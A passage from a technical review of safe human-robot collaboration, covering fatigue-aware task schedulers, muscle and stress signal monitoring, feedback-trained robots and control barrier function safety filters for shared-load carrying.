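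With one worker, giving D3QN a second robot was an improvement by the shared reward but increased violations. The mean completion time fell from 1,636 to 1,506 steps, while violations rose from 0.56 to 0.86 per episode. Violations also rose under the other three unmasked methods. A likely reason is that a second robot shortens the waits during which the worker would have recovered.

PF-CD3Q did badly with two people and one robot. All its violations occurred in that combination, at a rate of 0.10 per episode, and it took about 100 steps longer than unmasked D3QN, which had no violations. This case accounts for 60% of the total difference in speed between the two methods. Masked PPO was faster there than PF-CD3Q and had no violations, so the mask alone can't be the cause.

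### Lagrangian training and its failure here

After each round of learning, Lagrangian training compares the average cost C with the permitted cost d and updates the penalty w to w + α(C − d), where α sets the size of the adjustment and w can't fall below zero. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once it complies, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*.

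The choice between a fast and a slow hour, where the break-even penalty was 40 and the limit 2%, shows how this can go wrong. The robot always works fast when the penalty w is just below 40, which raises w because the 5% risk exceeds the limit, and always works slowly when w is just above 40, which lowers it. With α at 100, each fast round adds 3 to w and each slow round subtracts 2. Over a long training run the robot works fast about 40% of the time, so its average risk matches the 2% limit. But at any moment its policy is either over the limit or slower than it needs to be.

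Zhang and colleagues describe the same cycle in larger systems. The penalty lags behind changes in the policy's behaviour, so it is too weak at first and then overshoots. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) reduced the swings by basing the penalty on the violation's current size and rate of change as well as its accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, though so far only in simulation.

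Xue and colleagues suggest that the trouble in the duct factory was that violations were rare. An episode lasted well over a thousand steps and usually contained one violation or none, so the program had little to learn from, and the updates may have been unstable. They add that PPO needs more careful tuning than D3QN when the options are separate tasks rather than points on a continuous scale. PPO's need for tuning can't be the whole explanation, because PPO with a fixed penalty broke the limit less often than PPO-Lag did. Both suggestions are guesses, since no experiment varied the cost function or the tuning.

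A different use of the same training method supports the idea about scarcity. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes software that decides whether an AI system or a person should handle each case. Each case sent to the person adds one to their workload count, and the software must keep the share of such cases between a lower and an upper bound. Every decision affects that share, so training has a steady signal for adjusting the penalty. However, the workload count never goes down, so it would be a poor measure of fatigue in someone who takes breaks.

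The duct factory comparison was also somewhat unequal. The masked schedulers had forecasts from the particle filter, while PPO-Lag had none and was trained to cap a total cost rather than to keep fatigue below the limit at every step. So the experiment is good evidence for forecasting and masking when a limit must hold at every step, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned Lagrangian method could not have kept the average down.

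### Tighter limits

Xue and colleagues also changed the fatigue limit after training, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each setting. PPO-Lag took the same time to finish at every setting because it was trained with a limit of 0.95 and could not take a new one as input. PF-CD3Q adjusted because its mask compares its forecasts with the current limit. A supervisor could therefore lower the limit for someone returning from an injury without retraining the scheduler. That person would then get fewer heavy tasks, however, which may raise questions of equal treatment.

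With limits above 0.9, PF-CD3Q completed its orders within the 2,500 steps allowed and broke no limits. With tighter limits, it sometimes went slightly over. The forecasts assume ideal task times and omit walking, waiting and random delays, so they were imperfect even when Xue and colleagues supplied the true fatigue rates. In this model, people recover while they walk or wait, so omitting those periods should make the forecasts too high and therefore cautious. The violations were more likely caused by delays during heavy work.

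A delay also matters more when the fatigue limit is lower, because each extra step of loading closes 30% of the gap between the worker's fatigue and 1. That adds at most 0.015 for a worker just under 0.95, but about 0.09 for one just under 0.70. The overshoots at a limit of 0.95 are therefore small partly because fatigue rises slowly near 1, and they are weak evidence of how the scheduler would perform at a more protective limit.

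A designer could allow for delays by masking at 0.90 to protect a limit of 0.95, or by forecasting the longest plausible task time instead of the ideal one. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers methods that verify an action before the robot takes it, and notes that they require expert knowledge of verification. In its benchmarks, replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one worked better than masking. Either approach needs a trustworthy bound on what could happen, but PF-CD3Q has only a best estimate.

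A tight limit can also make the work impossible. The six-step loading job would raise even a fully rested worker's fatigue from 0 to about 0.885. With a limit of 0.85, the mask would permanently remove the job, and the order could not be finished unless someone split the job into shorter pieces or gave the heavy part to a robot.

### Simulated workers and real ones

The simulated workers tired according to the same equations that the scheduler used to predict their fatigue, so the filter only had to estimate the parameters. Real fatigue may not follow those equations. A worker's shoulder can be exhausted while their legs are fresh, and ten minutes' rest may help less in the seventh hour than in the first. The filter could partly compensate by changing its estimates, but a rate that fits the last hour might still predict fatigue poorly for the next task.

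The readings were also extremely precise, with a typical error of 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xue and colleagues tested larger errors too. The Kalman filters broke down, but the particle filter's estimates stayed usable and the schedules barely changed. However, these errors were random and tended to cancel out. A sensor that read 0.10 too low all day would let a worker at 0.60 start the job that the mask is supposed to withhold at that level. Fatigue in a real person also has to be inferred from signals such as force and muscle activity.

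It is also unclear what the limit means for workers' health. A fatigue of 0.95 is close to the highest value the model allows, and nothing in the simulation connects it with pain, injury or illness. The experiment shows that a scheduler can keep simulated fatigue below a threshold with little loss of speed, but physiological research would be needed to establish whether this threshold would protect anyone. PF-CD3Q has a shared reward and an enforced limit, but the fatigue it measures is that of simulated people, and Xue and colleagues say that using it in a real factory would first require reliable real-time monitoring of fatigue.

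### Earlier systems that hand tasks to the robot

Researchers have already tried simpler schemes with people. Merlo, Lamon and colleagues (2023), in *An Ergonomic Role Allocation Framework for Dynamic Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, used a motion-capture suit to track the posture of the trunk, neck, shoulder, elbow and wrist. Awkward postures add "wear" to each joint, and comfortable ones let it recover, along exponential curves much like those in the duct factory. Each joint has its own score, so low wear in the back doesn't offset high wear in the shoulder.

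Before each action, the planner forecasts the wear it would cause. If any joint would pass 80% of the maximum, the planner adds a penalty for assigning the action to the person. The penalty is so large that it works as a limit whenever the robot can do the action. In the main experiment, the person always had to do the last action, handing over the finished assembly, so the penalty could not shift it to the robot.

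A trial with one participant showed the value of keeping a history. Under a standard posture score, which rates each action separately, the person would have done all five actions every time, because none was risky enough by itself to assign to the robot. With the wear index, the robot began taking over actions on the second repetition.

Twelve healthy volunteers then assembled a corner joint from aluminium profiles, ten times alone and ten times with a robot arm. The robot took 179 of the 480 actions that the planner could assign, including 78% of those with the most awkward reach. The volunteers reported significantly less physical demand and effort when they worked with the robot. Some of that relief must have come from having fewer actions to do. Merlo and colleagues had not yet checked the wear index against physiological or clinical data. Each person also had to repeat every action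 three times beforehand to set the index's rates, which stayed fixed even if fatigue changed how the person moved. The particle filter in PF-CD3Q is designed to avoid that problem.

*Achieving productivity and operator well-being* (Calzavara, Faccio and colleagues, 2024) used a rule based on energy instead. A camera tracked when an operator assembling pumps moved from one task to the next, and software combined these times with known figures for the energy each task uses. If the operator's energy use passed about 4.3 kilocalories per minute, the robot took over some of their tasks from the next cycle, and the operator got extra rest. The original plan resumed once energy use had fallen far enough.

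In four-hour tests, the plan without reassignment met the target of about 63 pumps, but the operator used roughly 23% more energy than planned. When the software reassigned tasks based only on energy, output fell to 51 pumps. A version that balanced energy against time reassigned tasks nine times, met the target and kept average energy use within the limit. Individual cycles still exceeded the limit because the rule reacts only after the operator has crossed the threshold. PF-CD3Q is designed to act before that happens, but this makes it dependent on a forecast.

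Software can also shift work to the robot without setting a fatigue limit. Messeri, Bicchi and Zanchettin, in *A Dynamic Task Allocation Strategy to Mitigate the Human Physical Fatigue*, estimated muscle fatigue from 3D video and a model of the upper body, then divided the tasks to keep fatigue as low as possible. They compared this method with a fixed division of work in an industrial setting. Minimising fatigue is a reasonable aim when the robot has spare capacity, but on a busy day even the lowest possible level could be too high for the person.

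Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) review such systems in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They find fixed rules easy to understand, but warn that the rules may not capture the complexity of real collaboration. A worker can easily understand that the robot steps in when a joint passes 80%. The limit in PF-CD3Q is just as simple to state, but a worker who felt worn out while the software forecast 0.94 would find it hard to show that the forecast was wrong.

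## Robots that estimate a partner's limits from force, muscle and stress signals

Outside a simulation, a robot has to infer a worker's limits from measurements. Those limits differ between people and change during a shift, so a designer can't look them up in a table. Researchers have tried to estimate them from the force a person applies to a shared load, the electrical activity of their muscles and the timing of their heartbeats. Some have also asked people directly.

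### Learning a limit from how a person pushes

When a person and a robot carry the same object, the robot's sensors can measure how the person pushes, pulls and twists it. Zhu, Nguyen Le and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning of Human Constraints from Feedback in Shared Autonomy*, propose learning the person's physical limits from these measurements. They model the task as a Markov game, a Markov decision process with more than one decision-maker, in which the human and the robot share one task reward. The robot's limits follow from the design of its joints, but the human's limits are unknown and may change as the person tires.

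The robot must choose actions that, combined with the human's, stay within both partners' physical limits. This is a joint safety constraint because the robot can safely raise its end of a load only if the person can raise theirs. Zhu and colleagues call the set of permitted joint actions a trust region, but the term does not refer to the person's trust in the robot.

To find the edge of this region, the robot labels each joint action as feasible if the person's force exceeds a threshold δ and infeasible if the force is below δ, because a person who has stopped contributing may be in a position where they can't. A model then learns to predict the label. In the simplest version, the model fits a flat boundary between the feasible and infeasible examples.

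Suppose δ is 5 newtons, and a person applies 20 newtons with the load at waist height but only 2 at shoulder height. The robot would learn to keep the load low, which is right if the person can't lift any higher. But the person might also apply only 2 newtons because they are comfortable and letting the robot do the lifting, or because they are looking at the doorway, and the rule can't distinguish these cases from exhaustion.

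A robot that mistakes comfort for exhaustion mostly wastes time by avoiding harmless positions, but one that mistakes exhaustion for comfort can hurt someone. A person with aching arms might drag the load down with a force of 60 newtons, and the rule would label that painful position feasible. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring human limits with a picture of someone using this kind of strong force to pull an object back from the robot. They also assume that people apply extra force when they reach a limit, which is hard to reconcile with treating strong force as a sign of feasibility. A workable rule would at least need to distinguish force that helps the robot's motion from force that resists it.

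Even with correct labels, the robot would learn a person's limit only after the person had reached it, which may be acceptable if the result is an awkward reach but not if it is a back injury.

In a trial, two people each carried a heavy object with a robot five times. The robot yielded when they pushed it, and the researchers recorded the forces and torques. The two people produced different patterns, and each person's pattern varied between runs. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two people to individual strength and attributes such as height, but with only two people it could also reflect habit. The researchers didn't train the model of human limits or let the robot act on one. The proposal includes a shared reward and a design for an enforced limit, but nobody has yet shown that the force signal measures the person's condition.

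Zhu and colleagues also suggest using the method in rehabilitation, where the ambiguity would be worse. A patient with a weak arm may apply little force in every position, so the rule could label every position infeasible, including those the patient most needs to practise.

### Estimating fatigue from muscle activity

A muscle's electrical activity can show effort that the robot's force sensor misses. Electromyography (EMG) records this activity, usually through electrodes on the skin. As a muscle tires, the signal's average strength rises and its average frequency falls. Peternel, Fang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Selective Muscle Fatigue Management Approach to Ergonomic Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* that these changes indicate fatigue well when effort is constant but may be unreliable when it keeps changing, as it does in most manual work. The alternative is to measure effort continuously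 and calculate how much fatigue it should have caused.

Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2018) used EMG this way in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, with a robot that shared sawing and polishing tasks with a person. The robot begins as a follower, imitating the person and gradually learning the movement. When the person's estimated fatigue reaches a preset level, the robot takes over the physically demanding part. The person recovers some strength while supervising and doing whatever the robot can't.

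The fatigue estimate V runs from 0 to 1. While the muscle is working, V changes at the rate

(1 − V) × A / C,

where A is the muscle's activity as a share of its maximum and C is its capacity to resist fatigue. When activity drops below a threshold, the model treats the muscle as resting, and V falls at the rate V × R / C, where R sets the speed of recovery. The curves have the same shape as those in the duct factory, but the rate of tiring follows the measured effort instead of a fixed figure for each job.

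Suppose C is 30 seconds and R is 0.5, the value Peternel's group used. A fresh muscle then reaches a fatigue of 0.5 in about 69 seconds at 30% of maximum activity, and in about 35 seconds at 60%. Once the muscle relaxes, its fatigue halves about every 42 seconds. The model also treats light, continuous effort just below the resting threshold as recovery, so it could miss the strain of holding a tool still for an hour.

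C has to be measured for each person. In the 2018 work, people sustained an effort until muscle fatigue made the task uncomfortable. They also contracted the muscle as hard as they could so that the software could scale the signal. According to the paper's notes, this second test should be repeated whenever the electrodes are reattached, but C should remain usable unless the person's condition changes a lot, for example through training.

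This makes the limit depend on how people behave in the test. Someone who tolerates discomfort for longer gets a higher C, and the robot waits longer before helping them. If the true value of C is 30 seconds but a stoical worker's test gives 40, a robot set to take over at a fatigue of 0.5 would do so after 92 seconds instead of 69. By then the worker's fatigue, calculated with the true value, would be about 0.60. A worker who kept going to appear tough in front of a supervisor would get less protection than one who stopped early.

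EMG is also awkward to use in a factory, and surface electrodes can't reach muscles that lie beneath others. So in the 2019 paper, Peternel and colleagues estimated muscle forces from the force at the robot's end and the posture of the person's arm, which a motion-capture system tracked. Many combinations of muscle forces can produce the same push, so they used a detailed model of the arm to find the combination with the smallest sum of squared muscle activations. They trained a faster statistical model to reproduce these results during the work.

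This method assumes that people use no more muscle effort than the task needs. A nervous worker may tense opposing muscles at the same time. Much of that effort cancels out before it reaches the hand, so the robot would underestimate it. EMG would detect the effort in any muscle with an electrode.

In this later system, the robot holds the object while the person polishes or drills it. When the person tires, the robot can move the object to the position where the model predicts the person's arm will last longest, or turn it so that the person pushes in a different direction with rested muscles. Both responses adapt the work without limiting how much the person does, and turning the object stops helping once every muscle group is tired. The 2018 robot comes closer to enforcing a limit because reaching the preset level triggers a fallback, but that limit covers only the monitored muscles. The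 two papers demonstrate these responses in laboratory tasks. Researchers would have to follow workers for months to establish whether the responses prevent injuries.

Gil Andrés (2021) argues in the master's thesis *Combining Manipulability and Fatigue for Multi-Metric Authority Arbitration of Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* that a robot that waits for fatigue may help too late, since a tired muscle is more likely to get injured. A robot that responds only to posture never checks whether the fatigue it is trying to prevent has occurred. The thesis combines both measures. When the arm is well placed to push and estimated fatigue is below 0.3, the robot supplies 10% of the force needed to press on a surface. Its share rises through 30% and 60% to 90%, which it supplies whenever fatigue reaches 0.7 or the posture is poor. Each change takes about five seconds to give the person time to adjust.

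The robot never supplies more than 90% of the force. If the job needs 50 newtons, an exhausted person still has to supply 5, because the design has no state in which the person stops. The duct-factory scheduler could leave a worker idle.

### Trading stress against output

The signs of mental strain are less obvious than those of a tired arm. One common measure is heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to change under stress. Messeri, Zanchettin and Rocco (2021), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, used physiological stress measurements to adjust a robot's pace during an assembly task.

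Politecnico di Milano's *Cobots*, an account by the laboratory that developed the controller, explains the theory that too little stress leaves people bored, a moderate amount improves their performance, and too much harms both performance and health. The controller represents this trade-off as a game in which player H's goal of low stress is opposed to player R's goal of high productivity. Each player can adapt to the other's goal or refuse, which gives four possible outcomes. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

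*Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry* (Lorenzini, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that compares the worker's heart rate variability and time taken with reference values from the game after each round of the task, then changes the pace. A simple form of reinforcement learning rewards or penalises each change according to its effect on stress and performance.

Unlike a single score for finished parts, the game represents the worker's strain explicitly. But a Nash equilibrium does not necessarily protect the worker's health. Suppose each player scores 3 if both adapt and 1 if neither does. If only one adapts, that player scores 0 and the other scores 4. Each player then scores higher by not adapting, whatever the other does, so neither adapts at equilibrium, although both would score higher if both adapted. Player H is also only the designer's model of the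 worker, and a real worker may care more about a bonus than about staying calm.

The researchers compared the full controller with a robot that followed the worker's pace and another that varied the pace only to raise productivity. Only the full controller combined the highest productivity with a significant reduction in stress. It works through rewards and penalties, so it adapts to stress but doesn't enforce a limit on it.

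*PRO-MIND* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same trade-off. Its software calculates 15 versions of the robot's motion in advance, from the smoothest and slowest to the fastest and jerkiest. A chest strap measures the average time between the worker's heartbeats over 30 seconds, and the software compares it with the previous 30 seconds and with the worker's resting value. A shorter interval indicates stress. Because the heart responds slowly, a camera also detects frantic movements and self-touching. The robot slows by one step if a stress score based on these signs passes a threshold.

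Suppose a worker's resting interval between heartbeats is 0.80 seconds, or 75 beats per minute. The robot starts with the eighth motion. If the interval falls to 0.75 seconds, or 80 beats per minute, the robot switches to a motion two steps slower. If the interval lengthens again, the robot speeds up.

The published settings make speeding up easier than slowing down. The interval usually has to shorten by more than 0.02 seconds before the robot slows, but any lengthening can make it faster unless the software still classes the worker as stressed. If the interval shortened by 0.015 seconds and then returned to normal, the robot would not respond to the first change but would speed up by two steps after the second. Four such fluctuations would take it from the eighth motion to the fastest, even though the worker was no more relaxed than at the start. The camera and a separate check for gradual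 decline might prevent this, but a more cautious designer would make slowing down easier than speeding up.

Twenty-four healthy students and researchers tested the system by sorting objects for recycling with a robot arm. Each worked through ten boxes with each of three kinds of motion.

| Robot's motion | Boxes per minute | Errors per box |
|---|---|---|
| Always fastest | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| Always smoothest | 0.47 | 0.02 |
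| Adjusted to stress | 1.64 | 0.02 |

The adjusted robot was 24% slower than the fastest one, but participants reported less effort and mental demand, and their heartbeats indicated less stress. Workload and heartbeat intervals were similar to those with the smoothest motion, which many participants found needlessly slow. If every error spoiled one box, the fastest robot would have produced about 1.58 good boxes a minute and the adjusted one about 1.61. A shared reward that counted only good boxes would then have slightly favoured the adjusted robot, even without a term for stress.

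The experiment didn't include a robot working at a fixed moderate pace, which might have done just as well, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from measuring stress. Ten boxes took only about six minutes with the adjusted robot, which is too short to show how strain builds up over a shift.

*PRO-MIND* enforces one limit, on distance. The robot stops if someone suddenly comes too close while it is moving roughly towards them. The stopping distance ranges from 40 centimetres when the person is paying no attention to the robot to 25 centimetres when they are fully attentive, as measured by camera. Stress changes the pace, but no level of stress makes the robot stop.

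### Training on feedback and body signals

One way to reduce the ambiguity is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate, compare or correct a robot's behaviour and training converts their judgements into a reward. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 that applied this method to robots working with people and evaluated effects on both the robots and the people. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Five measured cognitive load, but only one measured whether people felt safe.

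Coroiu and colleagues then tested when a robot should ask for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 participants sorted crates that a humanoid robot delivered and removed. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to say whether the robot kept enough distance from others. Some could open the feedback form whenever they liked, while the rest received a prompt after every third crate.

The prompts produced about nine answers per person, compared with five, without a detectable increase in workload. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones, and they were worse at predicting how safe people said they had felt in a later questionnaire. The prompts appeared just as a crate was finished. Finishing it may have put people in a good mood, or the prompt may have come too long after the robot had passed close by. The question may also have encouraged positive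 answers because the robot always stopped in time, so its distance was technically sufficient.

This makes it harder to help the silent partner in the carrying task just by having the robot ask questions. A robot that asked "Are you all right?" every two minutes would get plenty of answers, but a worker might say yes out of habit. Waiting for people to speak up also misses those who never do. Another four participants finished the experiment without giving any feedback, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. That is reasonable when comparing answers, but a robot at work can't ignore partners who say nothing, and someone close to collapse may be the least able to open a form.

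The experiment measured how informative the feedback was but didn't train the robot on it. A robot trained on it would still only adapt its behavior, because the feedback would become part of its reward. A separate stop button that always worked would set a limit, but only for harm the person noticed in time.

Physiological signals can also be used directly in training. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe a 2023 system for remote control of a robot that uses reinforcement learning to determine when to assist or alert the operator. The system uses a classifier's confidence that the operator is mentally tired as its measure of how tired they are, but these are different quantities. A classifier might report 95% confidence that one operator is slightly tired and only 60% confidence that another is exhausted.

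Learning by trial and error on people would also mean straining some of them. *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Human-Robot Teaming* (Singh, 2025) explores offline reinforcement learning, which trains on data recorded beforehand. Such recordings are becoming available. *MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025), for example, is a dataset of brain, heart and other signals, along with audio and facial data, from people working with robots. But ethical experiments stop before participants are in danger, so a robot trained on these recordings would have few examples of people near a critical condition, when limits matter most.

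Singh also proposes measures of how heavily a trained program relies on each input. These could identify a robot that has a heart-rate sensor but makes almost the same choices whatever the sensor reads. A manufacturer could truthfully say that the robot monitors its partner's heart, even though the monitoring does not protect the partner.

### Comparing the signals

The signals differ in how soon they respond, how much preparation they need and what they miss.

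| Signal | Delay | Calibration | Burden on the person | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force on a shared load | None in the reading, but the person must react first | A force threshold, then labelled examples | None beyond the task | Strain without a change in force |
| Muscle activity (EMG) | Fatigue estimate builds up as the person works | Endurance test, plus maximum contraction when electrodes are reattached | Electrodes on the skin | Deep muscles and those without electrodes |
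| Force and arm posture | Fatigue estimate builds up as the person works | Endurance test and a model of the arm | Motion tracking | Opposing muscles tensed against each other |
| Time between heartbeats | Up to 30 seconds in *PRO-MIND* | Resting measurement | Chest strap | The reason for a change |
| Ratings by the person | Until the person answers | None for a simple yes or no | Interrupts the work | Strain the person doesn't notice or report |

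Heart rate can rise because of fear, heavy lifting or a fever, and slowing the robot helps with only some of these. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, is also hard to interpret. In preliminary tests for *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, it climbed steadily as people worked, and the researchers couldn't link it to the robot's actions, so they used heart rate alone.

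Precise timing can help narrow down why a worker's body signals change. Savur, Kumar and Sahin (2019), in *A Framework for Monitoring Human Physiological Response during Human Robot Collaborative Task*, recorded several body signals on a common clock and automatically marked events such as the robot approaching. If a worker's heart rate rises each time the arm swings towards them, the arm is a likely cause. If it rises all afternoon regardless of the arm's movements, heat or illness becomes more plausible, and the worker may need a break or medical help.

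A robot could also use one signal to interpret another. If a person carrying one end of a cabinet stops pushing, they may be letting the robot do the work if their estimated muscle fatigue is low, but their arms may be giving out if it is high. When the signals conflict or a sensor fails, the designer has to decide what the robot should assume. Assuming exhaustion would cause some unnecessary pauses, but assuming the person is fine could leave an exhausted person holding a cabinet. The safer default is for the robot to stop, take as much of the weight as it can and ask whether the person can continue, provided that it can hold the load without their help.

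## Joint safety filters for robots trained on a team reward

Software has to keep the robot within the limits a designer sets. When a scheduler picks from a short list of tasks, action masking can remove the ones that would break a limit. An arm, however, can move in any direction and at many speeds, so a safety filter adjusts the proposed movement instead, usually using a control barrier function.

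### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function, h, measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Software that acts in steps applies the rule

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now).

Here γ is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up, not the discount factor. A system that starts within the limit and satisfies this rule at every step will stay within it, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) sets out. A smaller γ slows the approach to the limit.

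For example, if a robot and a person are 0.50 m apart and must stay at least 0.20 m apart, the margin is 0.30 m. If γ is 0.5, at least 0.15 m of margin must remain after the next step, so they must still be at least 0.35 m apart. This is a joint safety constraint because it limits their combined movement, which may close the gap by at most 0.15 m. If the person moves 0.10 m closer, the robot may move up to 0.05 m closer, but if the person moves 0.20 m closer, the robot must retreat by at least 0.05 m.

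The filter checks the robot's proposed movement against this rule and finds the closest permitted movement. When the person moves 0.10 m closer, the filter reduces a proposed advance of 0.12 m to 0.05 m and leaves one of 0.03 m unchanged. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) developed the form of this calculation that many later filters build on. The paper's controller repeatedly solves a single small optimisation problem as it runs, to pursue its performance goals while satisfying the safety conditions.

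A filter could also override the robot only at the last safe moment. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which presents a filter to assist racing drivers, explains that barrier functions give smoother corrections than such overrides but generally keep the system within a smaller set of safe states. Someone working beside an arm may well prefer the smoother corrections, even if the arm keeps further away than safety requires.

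The example assumes that the robot can change its distance from the person immediately, but motors change an arm's acceleration, so the arm needs time to stop. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes higher-order barrier functions for this situation, which also account for how fast the margin is changing. A limit on heart rate would need the same treatment, with a longer delay, because the heart may take many seconds to respond to a slower pace.

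### When no permitted action exists

Sometimes the filter's problem is infeasible, meaning that no available action satisfies the constraint. If the person moves 0.20 m closer but the robot can retreat only 0.03 m per step, the new distance is 0.33 m instead of the required 0.35 m. This is still above the 0.20 m limit, but if both make the same moves again, the distance falls to 0.16 m. The infeasibility therefore appears one step before the limit is crossed, which is useful only if the designer has prepared a fallback.

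Several constraints can also conflict. A robot between two people might be able to keep its distance from either of them but not from both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that testing constraints one at a time does not show that the robot can satisfy them together. Motor limits and unexpected disturbances make the problem harder, according to *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (2025).

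A common remedy is to add a slack variable, which in effect turns the constraint back into a penalty. The filter can then miss a requirement by some amount, with a penalty for doing so. In the example, a slack of 0.02 m would make the problem solvable. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that most methods of this kind do not guarantee safety.

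Designers can at least decide in advance which constraint to relax first. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) ranks constraints by how critical each part of the human body is, and tests the method on a robot arm with a camera that tracks the person's pose. With such a ranking, an arm that can't avoid both a person's head and their forearm would avoid the head.

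Another approach keeps a safe manoeuvre ready. *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) gave a remotely driven tracked robot several backup controllers and chose among them by estimating where the driver wanted to go. The robot stayed safe within the limits of its motors, although some of the backups, used alone, stopped the driver from reaching the goal. The obstacles in that test stood still, so keeping a safe manoeuvre ready was easier than it would be beside a moving person.

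### Uncertainty about the person's next move

The calculation above assumed that the robot knew the person's next movement. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that have to predict it. In 100 simulated encounters, a person walked towards a robot and passed on the left or right at random. With a plain barrier filter that ignored the uncertainty, the robot reached its goal every time but collided with the person in 16% of runs. With the same filter in simulated crowds, where a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians generated the people's movements, the robot collided in 38.8% of runs.

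A large fixed margin prevented every collision in the head-on test, but the robot reached its goal in only 14% of runs. Gonzales and colleagues instead trained a model to set the margin from the current situation, using the size of earlier prediction errors. With this learned margin, the collision rate was 2% in the head-on test and 3% in crowds, and the robot reached its goal in 78% and 85% of runs, respectively.

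Their safety guarantee covers one time step at a time, but a head-on encounter lasted 80 steps, so the risk adds up. If each step carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation over those 80 steps would be about 55%.

A robot that always prepares for the worst possible human movement may hardly move at all. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) avoids this by learning from data how people share responsibility for avoiding each other. In the earlier example, an equal split would let each partner close 0.075 m. But a worker carrying a heavy box at the end of a shift may be unable to step aside as quickly as the people in the data. For teams of robots, *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) never assigns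 a robot more of the avoidance than it can physically perform. A filter for human partners could likewise shift more of the avoidance to the robot as the person tires.

### SAGE and the shared load

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, combined a joint safety filter with a shared reward. In simulation, three carriers move one load through nine courses of narrow gates, tight turns and corridors. Each carrier's own policy proposes how far to step and turn. Because the load is rigid, one carrier's step also moves the others' ends, so a single filter takes all three proposals and finds the closest combination that satisfies the constraints.

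Each policy is a decision tree, in which yes-or-no tests on the robot's observations lead to a simple formula for its movement. An engineer can therefore trace which tests produced a turn. The filter may still change the movement afterwards, so anyone investigating an accident would need a record of both the policy's output and the filter's change.

Li and colleagues compared five versions. The first had no filter. The second used the filter throughout training, and the other three also changed how the robots learned.

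| Version | Successful runs | Collision steps per 1,000 | Runs with a dropped load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter alone | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Filter and team-level correction | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% |
| Filter and softened training step | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |
| SAGE (filter and both changes) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter alone cut collisions by 98.5% but lowered the success rate by eight percentage points. That comparison probably overstates how well the unfiltered team did. The unfiltered team collided in about one step in eight and still completed two thirds of its runs, so some of its successes must have included collisions that a hospital or factory would not tolerate.

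Dropped loads are a more serious concern. The filter more than doubled them, and even SAGE dropped more loads than the unfiltered team. The filter corrects the carriers' steps to keep them clear of obstacles, and these corrections may pull against the other carriers' grips. A falling table is as dangerous to a person holding one end as a collision with a wall. A constraint on one kind of harm can therefore increase another kind that the designer did not account for or relied on the reward to discourage.

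SAGE succeeded more often than the unfiltered team on six of the nine courses and less often on the other three. Its largest shortfall was on the Needle Gate course, where it succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the unfiltered team.

### Why training must account for the filter

When a filter replaces a robot's unsafe proposal, the team reward depends only on the replacement. In the distance example, proposals to advance 0.08 m and 0.12 m both become 0.05 m. The person sees the same movement and the team earns the same reward, so the reward gives the robot no incentive to choose one proposal over the other or to learn to propose 0.05 m. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Tracing the reward back through the filter doesn't show how to improve the proposal either, because a small change to the proposal doesn't change the reward.

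*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) adds that some learning methods overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter always repairs them. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a robot can also come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. This dependence is harmless while the filter is running, but in a shared workspace a camera failure could stop the filter.

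SAGE's softened training step restores the missing signal. Used only during training, it pulls an unsafe proposal most of the way back to the limit instead of all the way, leaving 1/(1 + κ) of the original excess, where κ sets the strength of the pull. With κ at 4, the proposal of 0.12 m becomes 0.064 m and the proposal of 0.08 m becomes 0.056 m. Because the results now differ, the robots can learn that the smaller proposal needs less correction. The exact filter still determines how the robots move.

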